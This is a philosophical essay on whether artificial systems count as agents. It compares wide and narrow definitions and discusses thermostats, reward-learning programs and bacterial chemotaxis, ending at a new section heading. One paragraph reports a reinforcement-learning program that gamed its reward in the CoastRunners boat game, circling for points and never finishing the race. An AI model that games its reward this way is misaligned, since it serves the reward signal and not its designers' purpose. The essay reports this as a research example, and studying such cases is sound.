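# Wide and narrow notions of agency in artificial systems

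## What the wide and narrow notions say

In the most general sense, an agent is something that acts. Computer scientists apply the term to almost any program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and responds to it. Many philosophers and biologists reserve it for beings that meet a stricter condition, such as having intentions or being alive. The disagreement is partly about words and partly about what a system must be like before its behaviour counts as its own doing.

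During the day, a sensor and a motor open an electric door when a visitor comes near. At night, with the power off, the visitor pushes the same door open by hand. Most people would agree that the visitor did something at night, but few would say the electric door did anything in the same sense during the day, even though "the door opened" is good English. Ferrero (2022), in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, starts from a similar contrast between doings and mere happenings, and warns that the usual short formulas do not capture it. For example, if agency is the capacity to make things happen, then the sun is an agent when it causes sunburn.

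In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong (2025) separates two questions that the example raises. The first is whether a piece of behaviour is something the system did or something that merely happened to it. Someone who raises a hand in greeting does something, whereas a hand that rises because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain is something that happens to the person. The second is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have mostly studied healthy adult humans, whose ability to act nobody doubts, so they have gone straight to the first question. With an electric door or a computer program, one has to settle whether the system can act before asking which of its behaviours are actions. According to Wong, AI researchers have largely assumed that it can.

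### The wide definitions

The loosest definition comes from *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue there that a program can do good or evil without free will or mental states, and they need a notion of agent that allows for this. They first define an agent as a system within an environment that initiates a transformation there, produces an effect or exerts power. The system that undergoes the effect is the patient. Their example of an agent is a human being called Jan, and they accept that, so far, "there is no difference between Jan and an earthquake". An earthquake perceives nothing, so the definition does not require sensing.

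Floridi and Sanders require more of an agent. They treat it as a transition system, which is anything with a set of states and rules for moving between them, and they require three properties. The system is interactive if a stimulus can change its state, autonomous if it can change state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules themselves. The electric door is interactive. If it also slides shut after a few seconds, an onlooker who doesn't know about the timer inside will find it autonomous too. It is not adaptable if its delay and trigger distance are fixed, but a door that learned to stay open longer on busy mornings would be.

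The onlooker matters because a system has the three properties only relative to what Floridi and Sanders call a level of abstraction, which is a finite set of observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed range of values, plus a statement of which feature of the system it represents. One person may record a traffic light as red, amber or green and another may record the wavelength of its light, so they study the same system at two levels. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) gives further examples. A rock is not interactive for someone who watches it for ten seconds from ten metres away, but over centuries it erodes and so changes state. A swinging pendulum looks only autonomous if the observer ignores gravity and air resistance. It becomes adaptable when the observer includes air resistance, and interactive when the observer also includes the whistling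 sound it makes. A learning program has all three properties for a user who sees only its dealings with its surroundings, but for someone who reads the code it merely follows rules and so is not adaptable.

The textbook definition of an agent in AI requires sensing. In the 1995 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig call an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors (later editions say "actuators"). This excludes earthquakes, which have no sensors, but includes the electric door, since an agent need not adapt. The 2020 edition, which Wong quotes, defines the whole field as the study of such agents, each of which implements a function from sequences of percepts to actions. Engineers call such a rule a policy, and it may involve chance.

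Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, point out that the textbook definition excludes little. If receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. They therefore define an autonomous agent more narrowly, as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and through its actions affects what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally affect its later input and because it runs once and then waits for someone to call it again. A spell checker that a writer starts by hand fails for the same reasons, but one that monitors typing and corrects errors continuously might qualify. Whether a system is an agent also depends on its environment, since a robot whose only sensor is a camera is not an agent in a dark room.

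Even so, the definition remains wide. Franklin and Graesser concede that a thermostat satisfies it, and the electric door arguably does too, since opening lets the visitor walk out of the sensor's range. The definition doesn't require that a system's "own agenda" originate in the system. The agenda may consist of drives that evolved, as in animals, or of goals that a designer put in, as in software.

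Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings proposed a weak and a strong notion of agency in 1995. An agent in the weak sense operates without direct human intervention, responds to changes in its environment, takes the initiative in pursuing goals, and communicates with other agents or with people. The communication requirement goes beyond the other definitions, and Franklin and Graesser wonder whether a payroll program with a graphical interface would meet it. The strong notion also requires designers to conceive or build the system using concepts usually applied to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. This requires less than the philosophers' idea of an agent with a mind, though it sounds similar. An engineer can give a program a data structure called "intentions" and use it to organise the program's behaviour, but a philosopher may still deny that the program intends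 anything.

### Whether "agent" adds anything to "cause"

The philosopher van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that Floridi and Sanders' first definition of an agent may be too broad to be useful, because it covers both a person, Jan, and an earthquake. Both are natural systems subject to natural laws, and the existence of either changes its surroundings, but the words "cause" and "force" already describe what they have in common. Replying that agents initiate changes adds nothing, since causes and forces do too. Writers then need adjectives to distinguish kinds of agent, as when Floridi calls a language model an "intelligence-free" agent. Van Lier considers this practice unnecessary rather than mistaken, because philosophers of action already use "agent" in a way that distinguishes Jan from the earthquake, since Jan seems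 to have some control over how he changes his environment.

This objection succeeds if the first definition sorts the world into agents and other things, but the definition could be more modest and describe only a role. Ferrero points out that "agent" can name a role as well as a kind of being. When a spasm moves someone's arm, that person is still an agent by kind but is not the agent of the movement. Floridi and Sanders' "agent" and "patient" are much like a pair of roles. In an earthquake, the moving ground is the agent and the damaged town is the patient. This usage is harmless, although "cause" would work just as well.

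The three further properties are harder to dismiss, because they distinguish agents from mere causes. A stone that breaks a window is a cause, but to a person watching from the street it does not change the rules by which it moves, so on the full account it is not an agent. The trouble is that whether something counts as an agent depends on the level at which it is observed. In the pendulum example, each added observable brings a further property and none takes the autonomy away, so a sufficiently attentive observer would have to call the pendulum an agent. The learning program, however, stops counting as an agent when someone opens the source code. Floridi and Sanders partly answer this by insisting that one must fix the level before asking the question and that different purposes call for different levels. This defence works where the purpose is clear, but it does not help a person who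 wants to know whether the program is an agent regardless of who is looking.

None of the three properties requires a goal or any kind of control. An alarm clock is "autonomous" to the extent that it changes state with no stimulus at the time. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that the tentacles of an octopus meet all three criteria, which would make an animal's limbs agents. So the full account does add something to "cause", but not the control that van Lier was asking for. The stricter notions are quite different attempts to supply that control.

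### Three stricter conditions

The most influential proposal in philosophy explains action by its mental causes. Donald Davidson developed it in essays from 1963 onwards. As Longin (2020) summarises it in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, something is an action only if the agent does it intentionally, for reasons, and the right beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. The visitor at the door wants to get inside and believes that pushing will achieve this. Together, the desire and the belief cause the push and explain why it made sense from the visitor's point of view. The words "in the right way" exclude accidents. If the wish to get in makes the visitor so nervous that they stumble against the door and it gives way, the same desire and belief have led to the same result, but the visitor has not opened the door intentionally. Davidson at first thought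 that intentions reduce to beliefs and desires, but later treated them as states in their own right. The theory clearly separates action from other behaviour, but Longin notes that it has difficulty accounting for the many things people do automatically every day, and for young children, who seem to act before they have the full set of mental states.

The biological proposal concerns where a system's goals come from. The electric door has a purpose, but that purpose belongs to the people who installed it, and the door would go on existing if it never opened again. Much of what an organism does keeps it alive, and it dies if it stops. Some theorists conclude that only such a system has goals of its own. In *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, Desmond describes the main school of this kind, which uses the concept of autopoiesis, or self-production. An organism continually makes and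 maintains itself, and self-maintenance is the overarching goal that directs its behaviour. On this view, an organism is unlike an aeroplane, which needs engineers to design it and a pilot to steer it. The condition does not require beliefs, so a single cell could meet it, but it would exclude even a very sophisticated machine if all the machine's goals came from its designers.

The remaining proposal defines agency by whether what happens is up to the system. Helen Steward gives the fullest defence of it. She argues that an agent, when it acts, settles matters that the earlier state of the world left open, so there could be no agents in a world where the past fixed every later event. Van Lier adopts the phrase for artificial systems, defining an agent as an entity that things can be up to and that acts autonomously to that extent. Such an entity need not control everything it does. People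 breathe, and walk while thinking of something else, but they can intervene in both. The obvious worry about machines is that the designer has settled everything in advance. Desmond raises a parallel worry about living things. If natural selection has already fixed how an organism will respond to each kind of situation, the organism does not cause its own behaviour any more than a robot lawnmower does.

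Self-driving laboratories show how hard this last condition is to apply. In them, an AI system generates hypotheses, designs experiments to test them and runs the experiments on a robotic platform. Researchers call these laboratories autonomous, and they are, compared with a machine that only performs experiments. But Van Lier points out that the platform allows only certain experiments and that the way of forming hypotheses is often predetermined. One could therefore describe the same laboratory as a higher level of automation, in which the machine takes over the scientist's routine work as well as the technician's. Van Lier leaves the question undecided. The better argument for a stricter notion is perhaps that it prompts this question, which nobody would have a reason to ask under the wide definitions because the laboratory senses and acts and is plainly an agent.

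### Four concepts of agent, and a conflict of labels

Dividing notions of agency into wide and narrow is a simplification. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguishes four concepts of agent, each from a different field.

The minimal concept requires only that a system do something, as opposed to having something done to it. Okasha illustrates this with an example from Fred Dretske. When a rat moves its paw towards a lever, the immediate cause of the movement is inside the rat, but when a scientist takes hold of the paw and moves it, the immediate cause is outside. By this test the electric door is an agent during the day, when its own motor moves it, but not at night, when the visitor pushes it. Hearts and mitochondria also qualify. A species does not, because extinction happens to it when its members die.

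In AI, an intelligent agent is a system that senses its environment and changes its behaviour accordingly. This flexibility is its distinguishing feature. The simplest kind responds only to what it currently senses, as an electric door does, while more complex ones learn or plan ahead towards a goal. Practically all organisms are intelligent agents in this sense, and so are cells, organelles and the immune system.

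Economists work with the rational agent, whose choices maximise utility. Utility here is a purely behavioural concept and doesn't refer to a feeling of satisfaction. Consistent choices require, among other things, that an agent that prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. If an agent's choices are consistent, one can assign numbers to the options so that the agent always picks the available option with the highest number. The agent then behaves as if it were maximising a quantity, whether or not it represents one. Researchers have tested rats, pigeons and insects for this kind of consistency.

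An intentional agent, in Davidson's sense, is one whose beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour. A bacterium that swims towards oxygen is not an intentional agent, because nobody thinks it believes there is oxygen ahead.

Of the three stricter conditions, only the mental one has a counterpart in Okasha's list, the intentional agent. Okasha observes that none of his four concepts expresses the autonomy that seems to set whole organisms apart from other flexible, goal-directed systems, including their own cells. The biological condition and the idea of what is up to a system are both attempts to say what that autonomy consists in. The definitions therefore can't all be ranked from loose to strict, because a bacterium may have goals of its own and no beliefs, and a machine with beliefs but no stake in its own survival is at least conceivable.

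Writers draw the line between "broad" and "narrow" agency in different places. Longin calls Davidson's notion narrow and nearly every other notion broad, including the definition by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. On that definition, an agent must distinguish itself from its environment, be the active source of its interactions with it, and follow norms that it generates itself. Longin argues that AI systems meet these conditions, but Barandiaran and colleagues doubt that machines do, so a definition that Longin calls broad may exclude every existing machine when they apply it. Desmond also reserves "narrow" for agency as a mental capacity, and calls it broad agency when an entity causes its own behaviour. Van Lier, however, calls for a narrower notion than Floridi's, one on which things can be up to the system, and this is close to what Desmond calls broad.

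From here on, the *wide notion* of agency is that any system that senses its surroundings and acts on them is an agent, whoever set its goal. Floridi and Sanders' first definition is the loosest version and does not even require sensing. The *narrow notion* adds a further condition, for which there are three candidates. A system meets the *mental condition* if it acts because of its own beliefs, desires or intentions. It meets the *biological condition* if it has goals of its own that come from keeping itself in existence. Such goals are *intrinsic*, meaning they arise from the system's own organisation and not from a designer or user. It meets the *up-to-it condition* if the system itself, and not just its makers and circumstances, settles what it does next. The definition by Barandiaran and colleagues is narrow because it requires norms of the system's own making. The electric door is an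 agent only in the wide sense.

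## The thermostat and the game-playing program: goals set by someone else

A thermostat, unlike an electric door, measures the thing it controls. Suppose a resident sets one to 20 °C. The thermostat compares its sensor's reading of the air temperature with that setting, and switches the heater on below 19.5 °C and off above 20.5 °C. The heater warms the air, the sensor registers the change, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the system's response reduces the gap between the measured value and the target.

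The loop gives the thermostat persistence and plasticity, two features that the philosopher Ernest Nagel found in all goal-directed behaviour. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, define persistence as the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance. If someone opens a window in January and the room cools to 16 °C, the heater comes on and runs until the room is warm again. They define plasticity as the tendency to find the same course from different starting points. The room may start at 5 °C after a holiday or at 18 °C on an ordinary morning, and either way it ends up near 20 °C. Both features have limits, since a thermostat that controls only a heater cannot cool a room at 30 °C.

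Even simple physical systems have these features. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, and it gets there from any point on the side. Babcock and McShea accept that even a rock falling down a well is goal-directed to a minimal degree. They don't think the rock is an agent, so they treat goal-directedness and agency as different things.

### Purpose without a mind

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, which based a general account of purpose on feedback. They classified behaviour only by how a system and its surroundings affect each other, regardless of what the system is made of. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the system stands in a definite relation to another object or event.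 They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because the snake does not correct it once it has begun. A target-seeking torpedo, by contrast, corrects its course all the way. A cat chasing a mouse does something more complicated, because it runs towards where the mouse will be.

The account puts machines and animals on one scale without assuming a mysterious inner purpose. Rosenblueth and his co-authors even called the torpedo "intrinsically" purposeful. That word describes the steering, which happens inside the torpedo. The goal came from outside the feedback loop, from a navy that decided the torpedo should hit ships.

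Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways an observer can predict what a system will do. An observer taking the physical stance predicts from physics, and one taking the design stance predicts from what the system's makers built it to do. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. Someone who takes this stance towards the thermostat says that it "believes" the room is at 17 °C and "wants" it at 20 °C, and correctly predicts that the heater will come on. Dennett calls any system whose behaviour one can predict and explain this way an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

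Dennett's intentional stance makes the mental condition much easier to meet than Davidson's theory does, because talk of beliefs and desires need only predict the behaviour well. But the stance still has to be useful. Saying that a thrown stone "wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola, so physics does better. Dennett considers the thermostat the simplest artefact for which the stance works at all, but someone who knows the wiring gains almost nothing from using it.

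Babcock and McShea ask where a system's guidance comes from. In their theory, something larger, which they call a field, always guides a goal-directed thing from outside. A dung beetle rolling its ball away from the dung pile keeps a straight course by polarised light, and beetles could not find their way when experimenters blocked their view of the sky with small shields. A system is an agent to the extent that the guiding fields lie inside it. For example, a rip current may carry one swimmer away from the shore while another swims out to escape some noisy children. The second swimmer's desire for quiet directs the motor centres of the brain, which direct the muscles, so only that swimmer moves away from the shore as an agent.

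Babcock and McShea mean a kind of control that is compatible with determinism. The exact movement of a person's hand may determine how thrown dice land, but the person has no control over the result. Babcock and McShea borrow a definition that Dennett found in the psychologist B. F. Skinner, on which A controls B if changes in A reliably show up in B. Agency then comes in degrees, and a system with more internal layers of control generally has more of it. It isn't restricted to living things, and they attribute a little agency to a hurricane, whose rotation shapes its eye.

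The thermostat scores low on this measure. A short chain of control runs from sensor to switch inside the casing, but the guidance comes from the air outside and the resident's hand on the dial. This score depends on treating the casing as the boundary of the system. If the system is the whole heated house, the air temperature becomes an internal field that directs part of the house, and the house has more agency than the thermostat. Babcock and McShea say that everything changes at the boundary of the individual, and that the boundary is often hard to find. They also accept that an aimless beetle with its eyes covered has more agency than one on course, since less of its guidance comes from outside. This use of the word is coherent, but it separates agency from succeeding at anything, and most people who ask whether a machine is an agent want to know what the machine is trying to achieve.

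### Predicting behaviour from a goal

Dennett leaves the observer to judge when talk of goals is worthwhile. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this judgement into a calculation. The "device" hypothesis describes a system by a rule that maps inputs to outputs. The "agent" hypothesis describes it by a goal, plus the assumption that it pursues the goal fairly competently. The observer gives the two hypotheses equal prior probability, then watches what the system does. If *G* is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent hypothesis, and *D* is its probability under the device hypothesis, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the system is an agent is *G* / (*G* + *D*).

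They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on what lies in the cell ahead and which way it last moved. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves in each, which gives about 280 trillion fixed rules. An agent has one of just four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. It usually takes a best move towards that balloon but sometimes errs.

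When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its moves were more than 200 million times more probable under the device hypothesis than under the agent hypothesis. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were over 900 times more probable under the agent hypothesis. One triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but still came out as an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach that the detours mattered less. Another, which set off for one balloon and then went to a different one, counted as an agent only if the observer allowed for occasional changes of goal. A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps was hard to predict under either hypothesis, and came out as a device with probability 0.92.

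Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because the device description ("if it is colder than the setting, start heating") and the goal description ("keep the temperature near the setting") are about equally short. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contained a neural network that could play well just by reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead. Describing that network as a device would require listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas saying that it has the goal of winning at Go takes only a few words. So a purely reactive system can be a strong candidate for agency on this test.

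The result depends on what the observer counts as a possible goal. The test clearly classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, although Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls. Avoiding walls was not among the four goals, and the result might have been closer if it had been. They accept this dependence on the observer, and describe their probability as subjective because it includes the observer's background knowledge and biases. For the thermostat, this means that the test mostly measures how convenient a description is.

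### Swapping the heater for a cooler

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Discovering Agents*. A test that looks only at what a system actually does cannot distinguish purpose from luck. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would have been no bigger if the pipe had been wider. A firm that sets its most profitable price is different, because it would have set another price if it had learned that its customers were more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues therefore propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world and it had a chance to find out.

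They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. The experimenter then changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to choosing left. It will also switch if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way.

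The same experiments can reveal the mouse's goal. If the experimenter breaks the connection between the mouse's position and the cheese, the mouse no longer has reason to care about the ice, so its position was only a means. It still cares about changes in how the cheese is obtained. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm that, under certain assumptions, uses the results of such interventions to identify a system's decisions and the goals they serve.

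Now suppose that an electrician replaces the heater with a cooler and leaves the thermostat set to 20 °C. When the room is at 18 °C, the thermostat switches the cooler on. This makes the room colder, so the cooler stays on until it can lower the temperature no further. On a hot afternoon, when the room is at 28 °C and needs cooling, the thermostat keeps the cooler off. To keep the room at 20 °C, the thermostat would have to reverse its rule, which it never does, so it fails the test. It copes with an open window because switching the heater on still warms the room.

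Had the designer known that the thermostat would control a cooler, they would have reversed its rule from the start. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, though the thermostat alone is not. They regard this as an insight into simple systems, which often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. But the combined system counts as an agent because the designer does. A wooden doorstop combined with its carpenter would also count, since a carpenter who knew that the gap under the door was larger would have cut a thicker wedge. It seems more accurate to say that the designer is the agent and that the thermostat carries out the designer's solution.

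A thermostat could pass the test without help if it sometimes checked which way the temperature moved after it switched the appliance on, and reversed its rule if the temperature moved away from the setting. If it were wired to a cooler, it would make the room colder for a while and then correct itself. The resident would still have chosen the 20 °C setting. The test therefore concerns whether a system adjusts its means, which it can do even if somebody else gave it its goal.

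*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its notion of "functional agency" on this definition, and remarks that AI researchers generally set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans. Kenton and colleagues distinguish ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is, which determine how the ordinary ones depend on each other. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that they never define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent in one drawing and none in the other. This matters less for the thermostat, where it is obvious what swapping the appliance amounts to, than for a system whose parts nobody has labelled.

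### A program that learns from reward

Reinforcement learning lets a program do part of the designer's work by learning which moves to make, so the programmers do not specify them. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, describes the problem as how an agent can improve its behaviour by interacting with its environment, much as a baby plover learns to survive by hopping around. The programmers write a rule that gives the program a number, the reward, depending on what happens, and a learning procedure that makes well-rewarded moves more likely.

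Take a very simple game in which an opponent hides a coin under one of two cups and the program picks a cup. It receives a reward of 1 if it finds the coin and 0 if it doesn't. For each cup the program stores a number *Q*, which is its current estimate of the reward for picking that cup. After every turn it updates the estimate for the cup it picked:

*Q* becomes *Q* + *a*(*r* − *Q*)

Here *r* is the reward the program has just received, so *r* − *Q* is the error in its estimate. The learning rate *a* is the fraction of that error, between 0 and 1, that the program corrects at once. In this example, *a* is 0.2 and both estimates start at 0.5. The program picks the left-hand cup and finds the coin, so its estimate for that cup rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. It picks the same cup again, finds the coin again, and the estimate rises to 0.68. Programmers usually make such a program try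 the less promising option now and then. On one such try it picks the right-hand cup and finds nothing, so the estimate for that cup falls to 0.4.

Now the opponent starts hiding the coin on the right. The program picks left and loses three times, and its estimate for the left cup falls to 0.544, then 0.435, then 0.348. That is below 0.4, so it switches to the right cup and finds the coin. The program has changed its policy in response to a change in the effects of its actions. In games with many moves, the reward may arrive only at the end. A fuller version of the rule therefore adds to *r* an estimate of how good the new position is, so that credit for a win gradually reaches the early moves that made it possible.

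Programmers often stop the learning once a program plays well. If they had frozen this one before the opponent changed sides, it would have kept picking the left cup forever. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues count the whole training process as an agent but say that the trained policy, in general, is not one. The frozen program is like an ordinary thermostat, with the training process in place of the designer. This conflicts with Orseau and colleagues' view that AlphaGo's network is naturally described in terms of goals even though it only reacts. The two groups disagree because they ask different questions. Describing a frozen Go network as wanting to win predicts its moves, but if somebody changed the rules so that the player with less territory won, it would carry on surrounding territory.

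Even the number of agents may depend on how one divides up the program. In a common design, one component, the critic, predicts the reward for each possible move, and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose moves. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies two agents in this design, a critic whose goal is to predict accurately and an actor whose goal is to score well by the critic's estimates. A coarser description that leaves out the critic's predictions yields a single agent, which pursues the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference. This raises the same difficulty as Floridi and Sanders' levels of abstraction, because the theory does not specify which frame to choose.

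Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends calling such programs agents and explains why programs trained by supervised learning don't qualify. In supervised learning, a program receives examples with correct answers and learns to reproduce those answers. Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's account of agency, on which, roughly, a system acts when it has learned to produce its outputs selectively in response to its inputs. Both kinds of program do this. An image classifier, for example, learns to output "cat" when it receives pictures of cats. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is good for, so it can produce systems that use the effects of one output on later inputs to do well over a series of exchanges. Supervised learning, Butlin says, only improves the response to each individual input.

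Suppose programmers train one chess program to predict the move a grandmaster would make in a given position, and reward another for winning. Both may give up a queen in the same position, the first because grandmasters have done so in similar positions and the second because doing so has led to wins. Even if they play identically, only the second has been shaped by the consequences of its moves. Being shaped in this way is a thin form of agency, since it requires no ability to deliberate or to question the goal. The cup game is a marginal case, because the program's choice does not affect what it faces on the next turn. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's network to predict the moves of human experts and then improved it by rewarding wins, so on Butlin's grounds it would have become an agent, if at all, only in the later stage.

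*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency by the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, which is a stricter requirement than learning from consequences. The cup program has no such model. It stores two numbers, and its only information about what would happen if it picked the other cup is the stored estimate for that cup. A chess program that searches ahead through possible moves and replies does have such a model, so it meets the stricter requirement even though people decided that it should play chess.

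### Who is in control

Butlin's argument is about what training makes a system sensitive to. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, uses learning to explain how a program designed by others could meet the up-to-it condition. An agent needs control, which for Räz means that the mechanism producing its behaviour must belong to it. The mechanism comes to belong to the agent through learning. According to Räz, a human newborn is not yet an agent and becomes one by acting on the world and noticing how the world responds.

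Räz supports this with a simple learning model that chooses its outputs partly by chance, and compares it with two programs that cannot learn. The same comparison works for the cup game. A programmer who knows that the coin is always on the left can write a program that always picks left. It plays perfectly from the first turn, but the programmer has settled everything it does. A program that always picks at random is free of the programmer's choice, but it is just a random generator and wins half the time. The learning program starts out just as random, so Räz does not count its early outputs as actions either. Its later preferences come from its own interaction with the game, rather than from the programmer or chance, and Räz says that to this extent its outputs are up to it. In 2003, Dennett had made the related observation that designers can gradually hand over control to an artificial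 agent as it learns.

Räz does not claim that so simple a model is a full agent. Its designers still choose its structure and learning rule, and the outcome of its learning is predictable. The predictability is a serious concession, because a programmer who knows that the coin is always on the left can be nearly certain that the program will learn to pick left, and could have chosen to train it for exactly that reason. It is not clear why the program should have more control when training settles the outcome than when the programmer sets it by hand. Copying raises a further problem. Suppose the programmer copies the learned estimates into a new program. If control depends on history, the original controls its moves and the copy does not, even though the two play identically from then on. Räz's case is strongest where the program keeps learning in surroundings that its designers did not foresee.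 There it can settle things that they left open, and the copy, if it can also learn, will soon have a history of its own.

The program never chooses its own aim. It learned that the right cup was better, but not that finding coins was worth doing. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that this holds for AI systems in general. They may work without supervision, find new ways of reaching a goal and even set goals for themselves, but the goals they set are only sub-goals that serve a purpose people chose. Popa's example is a program that monitors a user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are ambiguous. The workings of the software alone cannot explain why this policy is sensible. One also has to know that the designers wanted people to seek help and considered an unnecessary warning better than a missed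 one.

Popa argues against moral agency in such systems, without denying that they are agents in some sense, and concludes that responsibility for failures rests with designers, programmers and perhaps the doctors who recommended the software. Noller, in *Extended human agency*, similarly treats AI as an extension of human agency, neither a mere object nor a subject in its own right. This is a persuasive account of responsibility, but it shows less about whether the program acts. An accountant who cuts costs because the firm's owner wants them cut is still acting. Popa could correctly reply that the accountant, unlike any game-playing program, has other goals and took the job to serve them.

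A program can learn to pursue something other than what its designers want. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game called CoastRunners and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming this would teach it to race. It found a lagoon where targets kept reappearing, and went round in circles hitting them without ever finishing the course. People had written the reward, so they may well have been responsible for the result, but the circling served no purpose of theirs. Humans set the program's goal only in the sense that they wrote the reward, not in the sense that the program did what they wanted.

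### Does an imposed goal disqualify a system?

Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion than Popa does. They argue that an agent pursues its own goals, and that a goal someone else gave a system is not its own. Engineers and users gave the thermostat and the game-playing program their goals, so on this view neither is an agent. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda argues that only systems that determine their goals intrinsically are agents. Thermostats and guided missiles are purposive systems, because they reach an end-state across many different circumstances, but their goals are derivative, since they come from the design. Behaviour alone would not reveal the difference, because a missile follows an aircraft's turns just as a cheetah follows a gazelle's.

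The obvious reply is that organisms did not choose their goals either. Natural selection gave cheetahs the tendency to chase gazelles long before any cheetah alive today was born. Selection even resembles the thermostat's designer. An insect with a fixed reflex cannot adapt if the reflex starts to have the opposite effect, but over many generations selection would probably have produced a different reflex. If getting a goal from an outside process disqualifies a system from being an agent, cheetahs and insects are no more agents than missiles are.

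A defender of the argument can answer that the missile's goal derives from an air force's, whereas the cheetah's derives from no one's, because natural selection is not a person and has no goals. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle whether a system is an agent. Breeders produced sheepdogs because shepherds wanted sheep rounded up, so the dog's urge to herd derives from a human purpose, yet a dog rounding up sheep is plainly acting. And if the parts in a scrapyard happened to fall together into a working thermostat, no one's purpose would lie behind it, but it would be no more of an agent than a thermostat from a shop.

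One natural answer is that the sheepdog, unlike the thermostat, has other goals that matter to the dog itself, such as eating and avoiding injury. The objection to the thermostat is then that it has no goals that come from keeping itself alive, rather than that someone gave it a goal. Fulda seems to hold a position of this sort, since he treats the intrinsic purposiveness of organisms as a separate question from how natural selection shaped them. The reply about evolution does not answer this version of the objection. But this version also makes the designer irrelevant, because it would not apply to a machine that kept itself in existence as an organism does, even if engineers had built it. The thermostat lacks such goals because keeping the room at 20 °C does nothing to keep the thermostat going, whoever set the dial.

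## The bacterium: goals that come from staying alive

Like the thermostat, the common gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* responds to what it measures, but it can starve if it responds badly. It swims by rotating six to eight stiff, corkscrew-shaped filaments called flagella. When its motors turn them anticlockwise, the filaments gather into a bundle and push the cell along a fairly straight path, called a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles on the spot until it points in a new direction. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, an average run lasts about a second and an average tumble about a tenth of a second.

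*E. coli* cannot steer towards food, but it can change direction by tumbling. *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains that bacteria are too small to compare the concentrations at their two ends while they swim, so they compare the current concentration with that of a moment ago. The cell tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractant such as sugar is rising, so it keeps going, and more often when the concentration is falling, so it soon tries another direction. The new direction is largely random, although *Modeling E. coli Tumbles by Rotational Diffusion* notes that the cell keeps some of its old heading. Biologists call this way of moving chemotaxis.

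Suppose, for simplicity, that the cell can swim only towards the sugar or away from it, at 20 micrometres per second, and that each tumble is equally likely to point it in either direction. If runs towards the sugar last 1.5 seconds on average and runs away from it last 1 second, the cell gets 10 micrometres closer, on average, every two runs.

*Escherichia coli Remodels the Chemotaxis Pathway for Swarming* describes the chemistry. Receptors in the cell's membrane control an enzyme, CheA, which attaches phosphate to a protein, CheY. CheY then binds to the motors and makes them turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active and the cell tumbles less often. Other enzymes then add or remove methyl groups on the receptors until CheA returns to its usual activity. This works as a short memory, so the cell responds to changes in concentration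 and ignores a steady level, whether high or low.

This chemistry can be described without mentioning a goal, and an engineer could build a small robot that climbed a gradient by the same rule. Some people think the bacterium has a goal of its own and the robot doesn't, because of what else happens inside the cell.

### How a cell makes itself

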